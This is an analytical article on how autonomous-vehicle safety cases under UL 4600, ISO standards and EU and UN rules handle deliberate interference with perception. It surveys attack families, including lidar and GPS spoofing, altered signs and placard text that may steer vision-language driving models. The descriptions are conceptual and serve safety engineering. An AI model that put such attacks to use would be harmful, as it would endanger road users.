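# Arguing in an autonomous vehicle safety case that deliberate interference with perception is an acceptable risk

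## Safety cases and attacks on what a vehicle perceives

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The idea is older than driverless cars. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that UL 4600, the main standard requiring a safety case for such cars, takes its definition from a British defence standard. Developers need this argument because nobody can test a vehicle against everything it may meet on a public road. In *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to the requirements. Engineers cannot list in advance everything the vehicle will meet, so the specification and the tests have the same gaps. Some risk always remains, and the developer has to argue that it is tolerable.

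A safety case mostly deals with accidental hazards, such as fog, a failed chip or a child stepping out between parked cars. The argument is harder to make when someone wants the vehicle to go wrong. Perception interference means any deliberate act outside the vehicle's computers that makes its sensors or perception software report something false or miss something real. A developer can rarely show that such acts are impossible, and so may try to show that the risk from them is acceptable. This is difficult because risk estimates normally depend on how often an event happens, and attackers choose how often they interfere.

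### From sensor signals to a driving decision

A driverless vehicle carries several kinds of sensor because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper) by Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describes what each supplies. Cameras give detail but do poorly in low light. A neural network turns each camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Lidar emits infrared laser pulses and uses the reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points with precise distances. Radar compares the radio wave it sends with the echo to measure both distance and speed. It keeps working in fog and rain, though its picture is coarse.

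The vehicle also has to work out where it is. A satellite receiver, such as a GPS receiver, gives an absolute position. An inertial unit, which measures acceleration and orientation, keeps updating that position when the satellite signal drops out. Many vehicles also match what they sense against a detailed map. Software combines these sources to estimate the vehicle's position, often to within centimetres.

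Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, lidar and radar into one picture of the surroundings. Early fusion merges the raw data before detecting objects. Late fusion detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then compares the results. For example, it might project a lidar box onto the camera image and treat it and the camera's box as one object if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds a threshold.

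After fusion, tracking links detections over time into moving objects, and prediction estimates where those objects will go. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an error in an early stage can affect braking.

Fooling the object detector often doesn't change how the vehicle drives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *SoK* that the missed object may still be too far away to matter, or the tracker may fill in the missed detection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), also in a paper titled *SoK*, work through a case in which an attacker uses laser light to put a non-existent car into the lidar data. A phantom directly in front of the bumper would cause immediate hard braking, but attackers still have difficulty producing one within about five metres of a modern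 lidar. A moving phantom at medium range is more feasible. The tracker registers it as a car, the prediction stage forecasts that it will cross the vehicle's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict. Testing the object detector alone would not have revealed this, and would have overstated the danger in many other cases.

All of this assumes a vehicle built from separate modules. Shen and colleagues reported in 2022 that industry preferred that design because engineers can debug it and write safety rules into it by hand. Zhang and colleagues left out vehicles that run on one end-to-end network or on a foundation model (a large general-purpose network). Such a vehicle may have no separate tracker to inspect, and reasoning about where an error stops spreading does not directly apply to it.

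### Hazard, risk and what remains

Several everyday words have narrow meanings in this field. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines most of them in ISO 21448, a standard for driving functions that depend on sensing. A hazard is a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle as a whole. If someone doctors a stop sign, the hazard is the vehicle driving through the junction, and the sign is what sets it off. ISO calls a circumstance that sets off such behaviour a triggering condition. In its example, which involves no deliberate interference, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

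Risk combines the probability and severity of harm. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has taken protective measures. ISO defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which is risk that society's moral standards make unacceptable in the given context. An acceptance criterion makes this definition concrete. For example, a developer might use traffic statistics to set a maximum accident rate per kilometre.

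Koopman and Widen compare these definitions with those of UL 4600 and find differences that matter for deliberate interference. ISO 26262, the older standard from which ISO 21448 borrows its definition of risk, defines harm as injury to people, and manufacturers using it tend to judge hazards one at a time. UL 4600 also counts damage to property and the environment. It considers the overall risk of the item, meaning the vehicle and everything else its safety depends on, such as maps and remote support. It also leaves the safety case to define acceptable risk, so the developer both sets the limit and assesses the risk against it.

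The broader view is useful because an attacker can do harm without causing a crash. A vehicle that cannot continue safely brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, but a stopped vehicle can also do harm. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports, later 74, from San Francisco's emergency responders of robotaxis interfering with their work, though none definitively led to injury. Nobody had attacked those vehicles, but someone able to make vehicles stop at will could cause the same obstruction.

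### A safety case in miniature

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that supports it, and the evidence on which the argument rests. In an invented example, the claim is that a vehicle's residual risk from braking hard for obstacles that do not exist is acceptable. The argument is that the vehicle brakes hard only when lidar and camera both report an obstacle, so a false lidar reading is harmless by itself. The evidence is that the vehicle never braked hard in 2,000 test runs with false points in the lidar data.

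Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram language that Tim Kelly proposed. The claim, or goal, is at the top, and arrows run down from it to whatever supports it. An argument step must lead to a narrower claim, and evidence attaches to that claim rather than directly to the step.

| Element | Usual shape | Content in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The residual risk from hard braking for non-existent obstacles is acceptable |
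| Context | Rounded rectangle | City streets, up to 50 km/h; the acceptance criterion |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue from the rule that lidar and camera must agree before the vehicle brakes hard |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The two sensors do not report the same false obstacle at the same time |
| Sub-goal | Rectangle | A false obstacle in the lidar data alone does not lead to hard braking |
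| Solution | Circle | Records of the 2,000 test runs |

Completing 2,000 independent test runs without a failure is weaker evidence than it looks. By a standard rule of thumb, it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 2,000, and even that holds only if the runs resemble what the vehicle will meet on the road.

The assumption is the bigger problem. It is plausible for rain or spray, which may scatter laser light without looking like a car to a camera, but not for a person who chooses to deceive both sensors. Khan and colleagues have simulated a combined attack of that kind. The possibility of such an attack is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a step of argument or a piece of evidence. It undermines the goal without casting doubt on any test record. The design rule also creates the opposite risk. If both sensors must agree before the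 vehicle brakes hard, an attacker can prevent the braking by hiding a real obstacle from just one of them.

Loba and colleagues recommend separating the risk argument, which shows how the design reduces the danger, from the confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. The doubt about the two sensors belongs in the confidence argument. A security-informed safety case is one whose authors have examined its hazards, assumptions and evidence for malicious as well as accidental causes.

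### Families of interference

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on perception into those that change the scene and those that send a signal into the sensor.

Some attacks change the scene by altering signs or road markings. Additions to the road surface can mislead lane-detection software, and patterns placed on a sign or projected onto it can make a perception model misread it. Other attacks use objects or clothing whose shape, material or pattern makes a detector miss an obstacle or mistake it for another.

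Lidar spoofing sends laser light that the sensor registers as its own reflections, so it detects objects that aren't there or fails to detect real ones. Radar spoofing does something similar with radio signals tailored to the radar. Camera blinding uses light to wash out part or all of the image. Curran and colleagues also list subtler attacks on cameras, in which infrared light, sound or electromagnetic interference adds false content to the image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of signal used to falsify satellite positions, delayed copies of genuine signals and synthetic ones. Either can lead the receiver to compute the wrong position, whereas jamming only disrupts reception.

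Written text is a newer route of attack. Some driving systems use vision-language models, which process images and words together, and an instruction on a placard may influence such a model as if it were among the instructions it had been given. This route depends on the foundation-model designs that Zhang and colleagues set aside.

Attacks vary as much in aim as in method. Shen and colleagues found some meant to cause collisions, some meant to make the vehicle break traffic rules, and some meant only to strand it, for example in front of a traffic light that it perceives as permanently red. Curran and colleagues complain that researchers usually show that they can fool a component but seldom that the vehicle then does anything dangerous.

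### Three standards and an awkward fit

Three standards cover different causes of dangerous vehicle behaviour. ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 (*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, 2022) covers hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification has a gap or the technology reaches its limits. ISO/SAE 21434 (*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, 2021) covers how to manage cybersecurity risk in the vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) calls the three complementary and argues that a platform for autonomous driving must address them all at once.

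Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign and a driverless vehicle passes it without stopping. ISO 26262 hardly applies, because every component worked as designed. ISO 21448 seems more relevant, because it covers a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly and its lack of robustness to variations in sensor input. The outside influences it considers include other road users, passive infrastructure and electromagnetic interference. But its scope excludes "cybersecurity threats", and ISO assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434.

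The definitions in ISO/SAE 21434 are broad enough to cover the stop-sign case. The standard defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit in an attack, and a weakness as any defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. A perception model that misreads certain patterns fits that description. However, the standard's examples come mostly from conventional computing, such as flawed security protocols, defects in hardware or software, and outdated cryptography. In the stop-sign case, the stickers are on public property, nobody broke into a computer, and only ordinary light reached the vehicle. The likely remedy is to make the perception model more robust, which is the kind of work that ISO 21448 describes.

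Deceiving a sensor is therefore partly a safety matter and partly a security matter, and the danger is that each team leaves it to the other. Safety engineers can exclude it as a security threat, and security engineers can exclude it because nobody breached a component. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) observes that researchers usually treat such attacks as a cybersecurity issue, and argues that work on ISO 21448's subject should also take them into account. That seems right, if only because the vehicle's behaviour does not depend on anyone's motive. A sign half covered by stickers may produce the same misreading as one half covered by leaves. The boundaries may change, since ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision and the comment period on its working draft of a new ISO 26262 vocabulary closed in March 2026.

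The standards also measure risk differently. ISO 21448 combines the probability of harm with its severity, while ISO/SAE 21434 combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility, meaning how easily someone could carry it out. An attack's feasibility doesn't determine how often it will happen. Almost anyone could put a sticker on a sign, for example, but few might do it. To add deliberate interference to the vehicle's overall risk, a developer has to convert one measure to the other, and neither definition includes a way to do so.

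## What UL 4600 requires about security and malicious acts

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement, an American nonprofit formerly named Underwriters Laboratories (UL), publishes it. A developer writes a safety case, and an assessor checks it against the standard's clauses, which include no driving test. The developer's obligations on perception interference therefore depend on whether the clauses cover it and how much they require the developer to show.

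### Clauses and prompt elements

Each clause of UL 4600 states something that the safety case must contain or demonstrate, followed by a list of prompt elements, which are specific matters for the developer to consider when meeting the clause. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), who presented the standard to a mining-safety group on behalf of Edge Case Research, which helped develop it, called these "seeded hazard lists". The lists are meant to keep a design team from overlooking hazards that none of its members has encountered.

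Prompt elements are mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. A developer must address every mandatory element and may leave out a required one only if it cannot apply to the vehicle. Recommended elements are advice, but a developer who leaves out a highly recommended element must record a reason. Koopman and Widen mention that the standard highly recommends adding the risks from all hazards into one total for the item, so a developer who prefers another method has to explain why.

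The lists are deliberately incomplete. In the scope statement of the current edition, UL (2023) expects design teams to add whatever matters for their own vehicle and its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions they designed it for. A developer who knows of an attack missing from the prompts should therefore add it.

UL 4600 sets no threshold for acceptable risk, as UL Standards & Engagement states, so the only limit is the one in the developer's own safety case.

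The standard doesn't prescribe technology either. UL Solutions, a separate for-profit company that tests products, notes that a vehicle doesn't need lidar if the safety case credibly argues that it can detect nearby objects. The standard also doesn't set a fixed number of test miles. The developer must argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and road testing is robust enough, both for the first vehicle and for each software update.

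### Origin and editions

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal for UL 4600 and later a guide to the standard, excerpted in *UL 4600 Guidebook Sample* (2022). He was also chief technology officer of Edge Case Research. Work on the standard began in 2018, and a panel of 31 experts considered the text, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Fratrik and Nneji write that the panel included developers, suppliers, academics, government, insurers and assessors.

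UL (2019) published the voting draft in December 2019, and the final text differs from it only in minor ways. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), followed on 1 April 2020, with prompt lists written for light road vehicles. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, risk, sensors and object tracking, but its published list of changes does not mention security. The third edition came out on 17 March 2023 and extended the standard to driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

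The third edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), appears to be the latest. The web store of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) still marked it as the most recent in June 2026. One of the standard's principal contributors had expected more frequent updates, writing in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide last updated in 2021, that they would come every year or two. Driving systems built on vision-language models have mostly appeared since the third edition, so its prompts are unlikely to mention attacks that use written placards. A developer using such a model would have to add prompts about these attacks.

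### How the scope statement divides security

In paragraph 1.5 of the third edition, UL calls information security essential but leaves its details out of the standard, apart from "a general requirement for a Security Plan" and prompt elements that may be unique to autonomous vehicles. The scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse and abuse, as well as physical attacks, for which UL gives the example of damage to a sensor.

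The scope of UL 4600 also includes two topics relevant to perception interference: operation with sensor data that may be inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or misleading, and human contributions to risk, including malicious physical acts. The people concerned include occupants, pedestrians, maintenance workers and people who are not using the road, so someone aiming a laser from a window would count.

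The Security Plan connects the safety case to conventional vehicle security. The scope statement doesn't specify what the plan must contain. Many developers would turn to ISO/SAE 21434, which Curran and colleagues call the primary security standard for road vehicles. UL 4600 permits but doesn't require the use of other safety and security standards, according to an Underwriters Laboratories statement carried by The Robot Report. The scope statement names ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as standards that can contribute to the safety case, but not ISO/SAE 21434.

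Under this arrangement, a security team could still make the familiar mistake of writing a thorough plan for networks, encryption keys and software updates without considering a doctored stop sign. The prompts specific to autonomous operation should prevent that omission, since attacks on perception models are a particular concern for autonomous vehicles. But the scope statement doesn't give the grade of those prompts. A developer has to address a prompt on sensor deception if it is mandatory, but can leave it out with a recorded reason if it is only highly recommended.

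The wording of the scope statement fits some kinds of interference better than others. The table gives one interpretation, parts of which a developer or an assessor could dispute.

| Interference | Wording that covers it | What the wording leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Smashing or covering a sensor | Physical attacks | Very little, since sensor damage is the standard's own example |
| Putting stickers on a stop sign | Malicious physical acts | Whether the sensor data are "misleading", since the camera image is accurate and the perception model makes the error |
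| Sending laser pulses that create a phantom car | Misleading sensor data | Whether a beam that damages nothing is a physical attack |
| Sending false satellite signals | Misleading sensor data | Whether the prompts or only the Security Plan should deal with the radio signal |
| Breaking into the vehicle's computers | Security Plan | Nearly all the technical detail, which UL leaves to other standards |

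UL 4600 has some wording that covers each row of the table. This improves on ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats. UL 4600 includes misleading sensor data whatever their cause, and its safety case covers the whole item, so the case has to include the result whichever team does the work.

### Clauses on sensing, perception and people

Anyone who registers can read UL 4600 online for free, but public descriptions of individual clauses are mostly second-hand and include little about malicious acts. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the clauses on sensing, perception and machine learning as they stood in the voting draft (sections 8.3 to 8.5). Cybersecurity was outside the review's focus, so the clauses may address it even though the review's description of them does not.

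According to Hoss and colleagues, these clauses specify claims that the manufacturer should support with arguments and evidence, but they don't prescribe how to test perception. For the claim in clause 8.4.1 that perception works acceptably well, the manufacturer must measure at least the false negative rate (how often the system misses a real object) and the false positive rate (how often it detects an object that isn't there).

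Deliberate interference can cause false positives, as when laser pulses add a phantom car, and false negatives, as when a pattern hides a pedestrian. But an attack can have little effect on average error rates. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in ordinary traffic, and a printed jacket makes it miss the wearer half the time. One person in such a jacket would hardly change the average over a year of driving, and a developer who tested only in ordinary traffic would never see the effect. The required false positive and false negative rates show the effect of interference only if the developer also measures them under attack, which clause 8.4.1, as Hoss and colleagues describe it, does not require.

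For machine learning, the scope statement lists training and test data that may be inaccurate, incorrect, incomplete or biased. It omits "misleading", which it uses for sensor data. The list seems to concern poor data collection more than sabotage, though one missing word is weak evidence. The scope also includes the effects of imprecise or incomplete simulation models, so a developer who tests spoofing only in simulation has to consider how well the simulator reproduces a real laser striking a real sensor.

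UL 4600 treats people as possible victims as well as possible sources of risk. The 2022 edition added a requirement to clause 7.3.1.2 that an authorised operator or occupant be able to leave the vehicle safely, on demand and unconditionally. The list of changes doesn't mention attackers, but the requirement matters if someone strands a vehicle to reach the passengers. If an attacker has stopped the vehicle in traffic, a passenger may be safer outside it or safer inside with the doors locked, and the safety case has to deal with both possibilities.

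A developer might argue that if a vehicle is spoofed, someone in a control centre will notice the problem and take over the driving. UL 4600 covers whether the vehicle responds properly to remote commands and sends its data out correctly. It does not cover whether a remote human can drive the vehicle safely, or any credit that the safety argument takes for human driving. The developer may still rely on remote driving, but it will need evidence from outside the standard that a person watching video from a spoofed vehicle can detect what the vehicle missed.

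### Excluding interference from the operating conditions

UL 4600 often lets a developer deal with a problem by excluding it from the ODD, rather than requiring the vehicle to keep working normally in every situation the standard covers. The developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself cause unacceptable risk. The same rule applies to excluding a problem by a "similar approach". This arguably includes assuming that attackers will not have certain equipment, since that also removes a problem from consideration.

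Even a simple exclusion takes work. In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes unpaved roads without lane markings and relies on maps and geofences (digital boundaries the vehicles will not cross) to keep vehicles off them. The developer also has to argue that it will quickly identify paved roads that have temporarily lost their markings during resurfacing.

In one example, a developer excludes snow from the ODD, but snow can still fall without warning while a vehicle is carrying passengers. The developer therefore argues in the safety case that the vehicle can end its trip by stopping in its lane in the snow. The developer also argues, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that location that the extra risk from occasional in-lane stops is acceptable.

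This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the second part. Suppose unforecast snow falls twice a year and catches 40 vehicles on the road each time, causing 80 in-lane stops a year. If one such stop in 20,000 leads to an injury, the exclusion adds 0.004 injuries a year, or one every 250 years. In a real safety case, weather records would support the snowfall frequency, fleet records the number of vehicles caught, and data on stopped vehicles the injury rate, so a critic could check each figure.

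If the developer excludes laser interference in the same way, the vehicle first has to detect that it has left its ODD. Cameras and other sensors can detect snow, but a good spoofing signal looks like an ordinary reflection. If the vehicle classifies the phantom car as real, it never begins the safe stop on which the argument depends.

The frequency of attacks is also hard to estimate. There is no equivalent of weather records for how often people aim lasers at lidar, and a low count so far may only mean that nobody has yet had a reason to try. The frequency may also depend on how the vehicle responds. Unlike snow, attacks could become more common because vehicles stop for them. A person who discovers that a cheap device stops a robotaxi may use it again the same evening, so the 80 stops a year could become 80 in a week.

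A developer can still exclude interference. It could restrict the vehicles to low speeds, show that they stop safely even when several sensors disagree, and argue that the harm from each stop is small however often it happens. This argument depends less on predicting what attackers will do. But the developer cannot exclude interference just by writing "no deliberate interference" into the ODD. For this subject, the exclusion rule may be the most useful part of the standard.

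### A duty to argue, with no level to reach

Suppose two developers test the same attack. In the first developer's tests, false laser points make the vehicle brake hard in 30% of attempts. The developer accepts the risk, arguing that attackers are rare and that following drivers usually have time to react. The second developer changes the design until the figure falls to 1%. Both could conform to UL 4600 if their arguments are sound and supported by evidence. A developer who never considered the attack, or who excluded it without giving an argument, could fail to conform.

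UL 4600 therefore requires a developer to consider interference and defend a conclusion about it. The developer must find out what an attack does to the vehicle or explain why that is unnecessary. No clause requires the vehicle to withstand a laser of a given power or a given number of altered signs. When Underwriters Laboratories published the first edition, it said in a statement in The Robot Report that conformance promotes more rigorous engineering but does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

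Mobility Engineering quotes Koopman's defence of UL 4600's design: "We're not standardizing the product". Vehicles differ too much for one test to suit them all. A laser test would be pointless for a vehicle that has only cameras, and a test of printed patterns might be of little use for one that relies mostly on lidar. The *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a standard tied to particular technologies could lock in outdated ones, which UL 4600 avoids by not requiring any particular technology.

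That reasoning applies especially to attacks. A fixed test measures resistance to the methods known when it was written. If the test were published in a standard, developers would tune their vehicles to pass it, and attackers would learn which methods to avoid. A written argument exposes the developer's assumptions. If a developer writes that nobody will deceive the lidar and the camera at the same time, a colleague can test that assumption by trying to do so.

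Critics can reply that an argument with no minimum standard lets the developer decide how much risk other people must bear. UL treats the level of risk society should accept as a matter of law, policy and ethics, outside the scope of the standard. That is reasonable for a body of engineers, but it leaves others to set a limit, and conformance is voluntary, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicles*. Regulators can set a limit, but until they do, pedestrians have no assurance that a vehicle meets any particular level of resistance to deliberate interference.

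The public also has little opportunity to check the reasoning. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer need not disclose any technical information from its safety case, and an assessment report gives the degree of conformance without the contents of the case. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of what deceives a vehicle would help attackers, but it also benefits a developer whose argument is weak.

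Koopman (2025) has since raised a broader doubt about safety cases in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*. Each safety case covers only one use in one environment, so Koopman asks who or what ensures that nobody misuses or deliberately abuses an autonomous system, and who or what handles its departure from that environment. A human driver does some of this without written instructions, for example by recognizing that something is wrong when teenagers point a laser at the car. UL 4600 makes the developer responsible through its prompts and its exclusion rule, but the developer can argue only about abuse that somebody has thought of.

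The lack of a minimum is hardest to defend for attacks that are cheap and well documented. The standard could require a modest test for these at little cost, while still requiring an argument about everything else. For attacks that nobody has invented yet, an argument is probably the most a standard can require.

### The lidar standard

Such a test would fit naturally in a standard for a single kind of sensor, such as UL Standards & Engagement's UL 4740, the *Standard for Safety for Lidar and Lidar Systems Used in Vehicles*. UL 4740 covers systems that run on 12 or 24 volts of direct current. *ULSE’s Lidar Standards can Pave the Way* explains that the standard evaluates whether a lidar withstands simulated operating conditions, including dirt and vehicle fluids. It includes mechanical, electrical, optical-radiation, cybersecurity and functional-safety requirements.

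The cybersecurity requirements call for individual components to be protected from attack throughout their lives. UL Standards & Engagement notes that an acceptable level of security may change over time, and lists emerging threats, changes in how people use the system, protection of external interfaces, security of the in-vehicle network, and software updates that deliver security patches. Most of these items concern someone who tampers with the lidar's software or reaches it through the vehicle's network. An attacker who sends false laser pulses needs no access to the software, because the pulses enter through the sensor's window, as genuine reflections do.

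UL Standards & Engagement's descriptions of UL 4740 don't mention spoofing or false reflections, though a generous reader might count that window as an external interface. The project notice for the standard, which the Laser Institute of America reproduced under the number UL 4700, suggests that these attacks aren't covered. According to the notice, the standard would include cybersecurity requirements but would not evaluate the devices' performance, which includes telling genuine reflections from false ones. A developer can therefore cite UL 4740 in a safety case as evidence that its lidar tolerates dirt and has protected, updatable software, but it needs separate tests to show that the lidar rejects false pulses.

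## Other standards and rules that ask for a safety case

UL 4600 binds only developers who choose to follow it. Other documents also call for a safety case, and some of them are law, so a developer that operates in several countries may have to make much the same argument to several readers. UL 4600 includes the result of an attack in the safety case, while the legal instruments mostly handle security through a separate approval.

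### Where a safety case is compulsory

PAS 1881 and ISO/TS 5083 are voluntary. PAS 1881 is a "publicly available specification", a kind of standard that the British Standards Institution (BSI) can produce quickly with a sponsor. BSI wrote the 2020 edition for trials of automated vehicles, and the title of the 2022 edition, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicles*, no longer mentions trials. PAS 1881 sets out the contents of an operational safety case, which argues that a particular vehicle can run safely on particular roads with particular staff and procedures. The British government's code of practice does ask anyone running a trial to write a safety case.

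ISO/TS 5083, *Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is a technical specification, which ISO issues when a subject isn't ready for an international standard. It gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems, including how to combine the results in a safety case.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for type approval, the official permission a manufacturer needs before it can sell a vehicle model in the European Union. It applies to fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. The regulation legally requires a "safety argumentation", which is similar in content to a safety case. The manufacturer must state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, explain the design measures behind that statement, and support it with a hazard analysis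 and test results.

The Commission amended these rules in March 2026. *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the amendment added provisions for automated valet parking and removed the limit on how many such vehicles a manufacturer could have approved. The clauses discussed here are from the 2022 text.

The United Nations is close to making a safety case compulsory in many more countries. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted common rules on automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come as two parallel texts. Both require a documented safety case. One, now numbered UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that use type approval, such as EU members and Japan. The other, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, is for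 a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to write it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force but could take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) say Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

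Great Britain will rely on the UN regulation for its safety case requirement. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle needs type approval and then a separate authorisation, for which the Secretary of State for Transport decides whether it can drive itself safely and legally. According to the UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), type approval will include an examination of the structured safety case required by the UN regulation. The government has not yet consulted on the details of authorisation.

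The Secretary of State must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when making that decision, but the Statement exists only in draft. The government published the draft on 17 June 2026, and CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives 9 September as the closing date for comments. The minister responsible expects the full framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).

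### Who reads the case

A developer writes a voluntary safety case for whoever it has to convince, such as an insurer, a landowner or a road authority. Under the EU rules, the reader is a national approval authority or a technical service (a testing organisation that acts for the authority). The authority doesn't have to check every step, but the European Commission asks for spot checks to establish that the argument is understandable and logical, and that the manufacturer has built what the documents describe. Approval means the authority accepts the remaining risk for the vehicle's entry into service, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life.

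The manufacturer can keep the hazard analysis, where an attack on a sensor would most naturally appear, on its own premises. It keeps the analysis confidential and opens it for inspection, for example at its engineering site. This helps keep the details from attackers, but an inspector must ask for the part on spoofing to learn how the manufacturer treated it.

Under UN Regulation No. 185, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the GTR, a designated assessor may do so, depending on the country. According to Inside Global Tech, regulators will audit the manufacturer's analysis of driving scenarios to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions. An inspector could use that audit to ask about lasers and altered signs, if they count as reasonably foreseeable. Researchers have published many such attacks, so a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable,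 though it could still argue that they are someone else's responsibility.

### Comparing the vehicle with a human driver

UL 4600 leaves the developer to set its own limit on risk. The legal instruments use human driving as the benchmark, which makes a risk from interference harder to accept than it first appears.

The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. It suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion, though manufacturers may use another. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 10 hours a day, would accumulate 3.65 million hours a year, so the criterion would allow about one death every 2.7 years. The Commission derived its figure from accident data and doesn't say whether deaths caused by an attacker count towards the total.

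If injuries from deliberate interference count toward the automated vehicle's total, the manufacturer can still argue that the vehicle is safer overall than human drivers, even though people sometimes interfere with its perception. In an invented example, human drivers cause 10 injuries per million kilometres on a given set of roads. The automated vehicle causes 5 in ordinary traffic and 1 more because of deliberate interference, for a total of 6.

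But the EU rules also ask for a comparison in each safety-relevant scenario. Stickers on a stop sign rarely fool human drivers, and laser pulses aimed at a lidar don't affect them. If "approaching a stop sign with stickers on it" is a scenario, a vehicle that often drives through without stopping fails the comparison, however few crashes it has elsewhere. If the scenario is "approaching a stop sign", the altered signs are a tiny fraction of the total and the vehicle passes. The result may depend on how finely the manufacturer divides its scenarios, so an inspector should look closely at that division.

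The UN regulation asks for safety at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver, and the draft British principles adopt nearly the same standard. The UK Government considered a numerical target but decided against one, partly because early deployments will be too small to give statistically significant results. Attacks are presumably much rarer than ordinary crashes, so the rate of harm from them will be even harder to measure. The argument about interference will therefore depend more on tests and reasoning than on road statistics. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) from ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

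### One deceived sensor, two approvals

The EU rules require a vehicle to be protected from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation No. 155, the cybersecurity regulation, under which manufacturers obtain a separate type approval. The hazard analysis in the safety file must cover cybersecurity threats to safety, but the European Commission adds that the analysis under Regulation No. 155 is to cover them. The cybersecurity entries in the information document that goes with the safety application are a type-approval number and a certificate number.

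Regulation No. 155 defines cyber security as the protection of vehicles and their functions from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its annex of example threats includes falsified satellite-navigation messages, so false GPS signals are covered. A laser aimed at a lidar is a debatable case, because the lidar is an electronic component but the attacker doesn't send it a message or enter its software. Stickers on a stop sign fall outside the definition because they don't threaten any component.

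When safety and security are approved separately, the safety engineers and the security engineers can each treat a phantom car as the other team's responsibility. Both teams can still obtain their certificates because each file is internally consistent, even though nobody has measured whether the vehicle brakes for the phantom car.

The same division appears in work on the UN rules. Officials are writing a guidance document to accompany the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on which cybersecurity issues manufacturers should report. The proposal would widen one item on the list from the compromise of a safety-relevant electronic control unit (one of the vehicle's computers) to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. Manufacturers would then report threats before anyone had broken in, but the item would still cover only computers. The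 proposal would also delete manipulation of the driving system's control channel from the list. If someone stopped a dozen robotaxis with a patterned board, the manufacturer could conclude that it had no cybersecurity issue to report, although it might have to report the stops as safety events.

The UK Government left cyber resilience out of the ten draft principles for Great Britain because it considered the topic "best dealt with elsewhere". The government points to the Department for Transport's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework*, which covers cybersecurity in the chapter on vehicles already in use, after incident investigation, rather than in the chapter on type approval and authorisation.

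There are decent reasons for separate approvals. Security needs specialists, and a manufacturer shouldn't have to prove twice that the same encryption is sound. The separation causes difficulty only for attacks that involve no break-in.

The table compares the position in December 2026. The entries on sensor attacks are interpretations, because few of the texts address such attacks directly.

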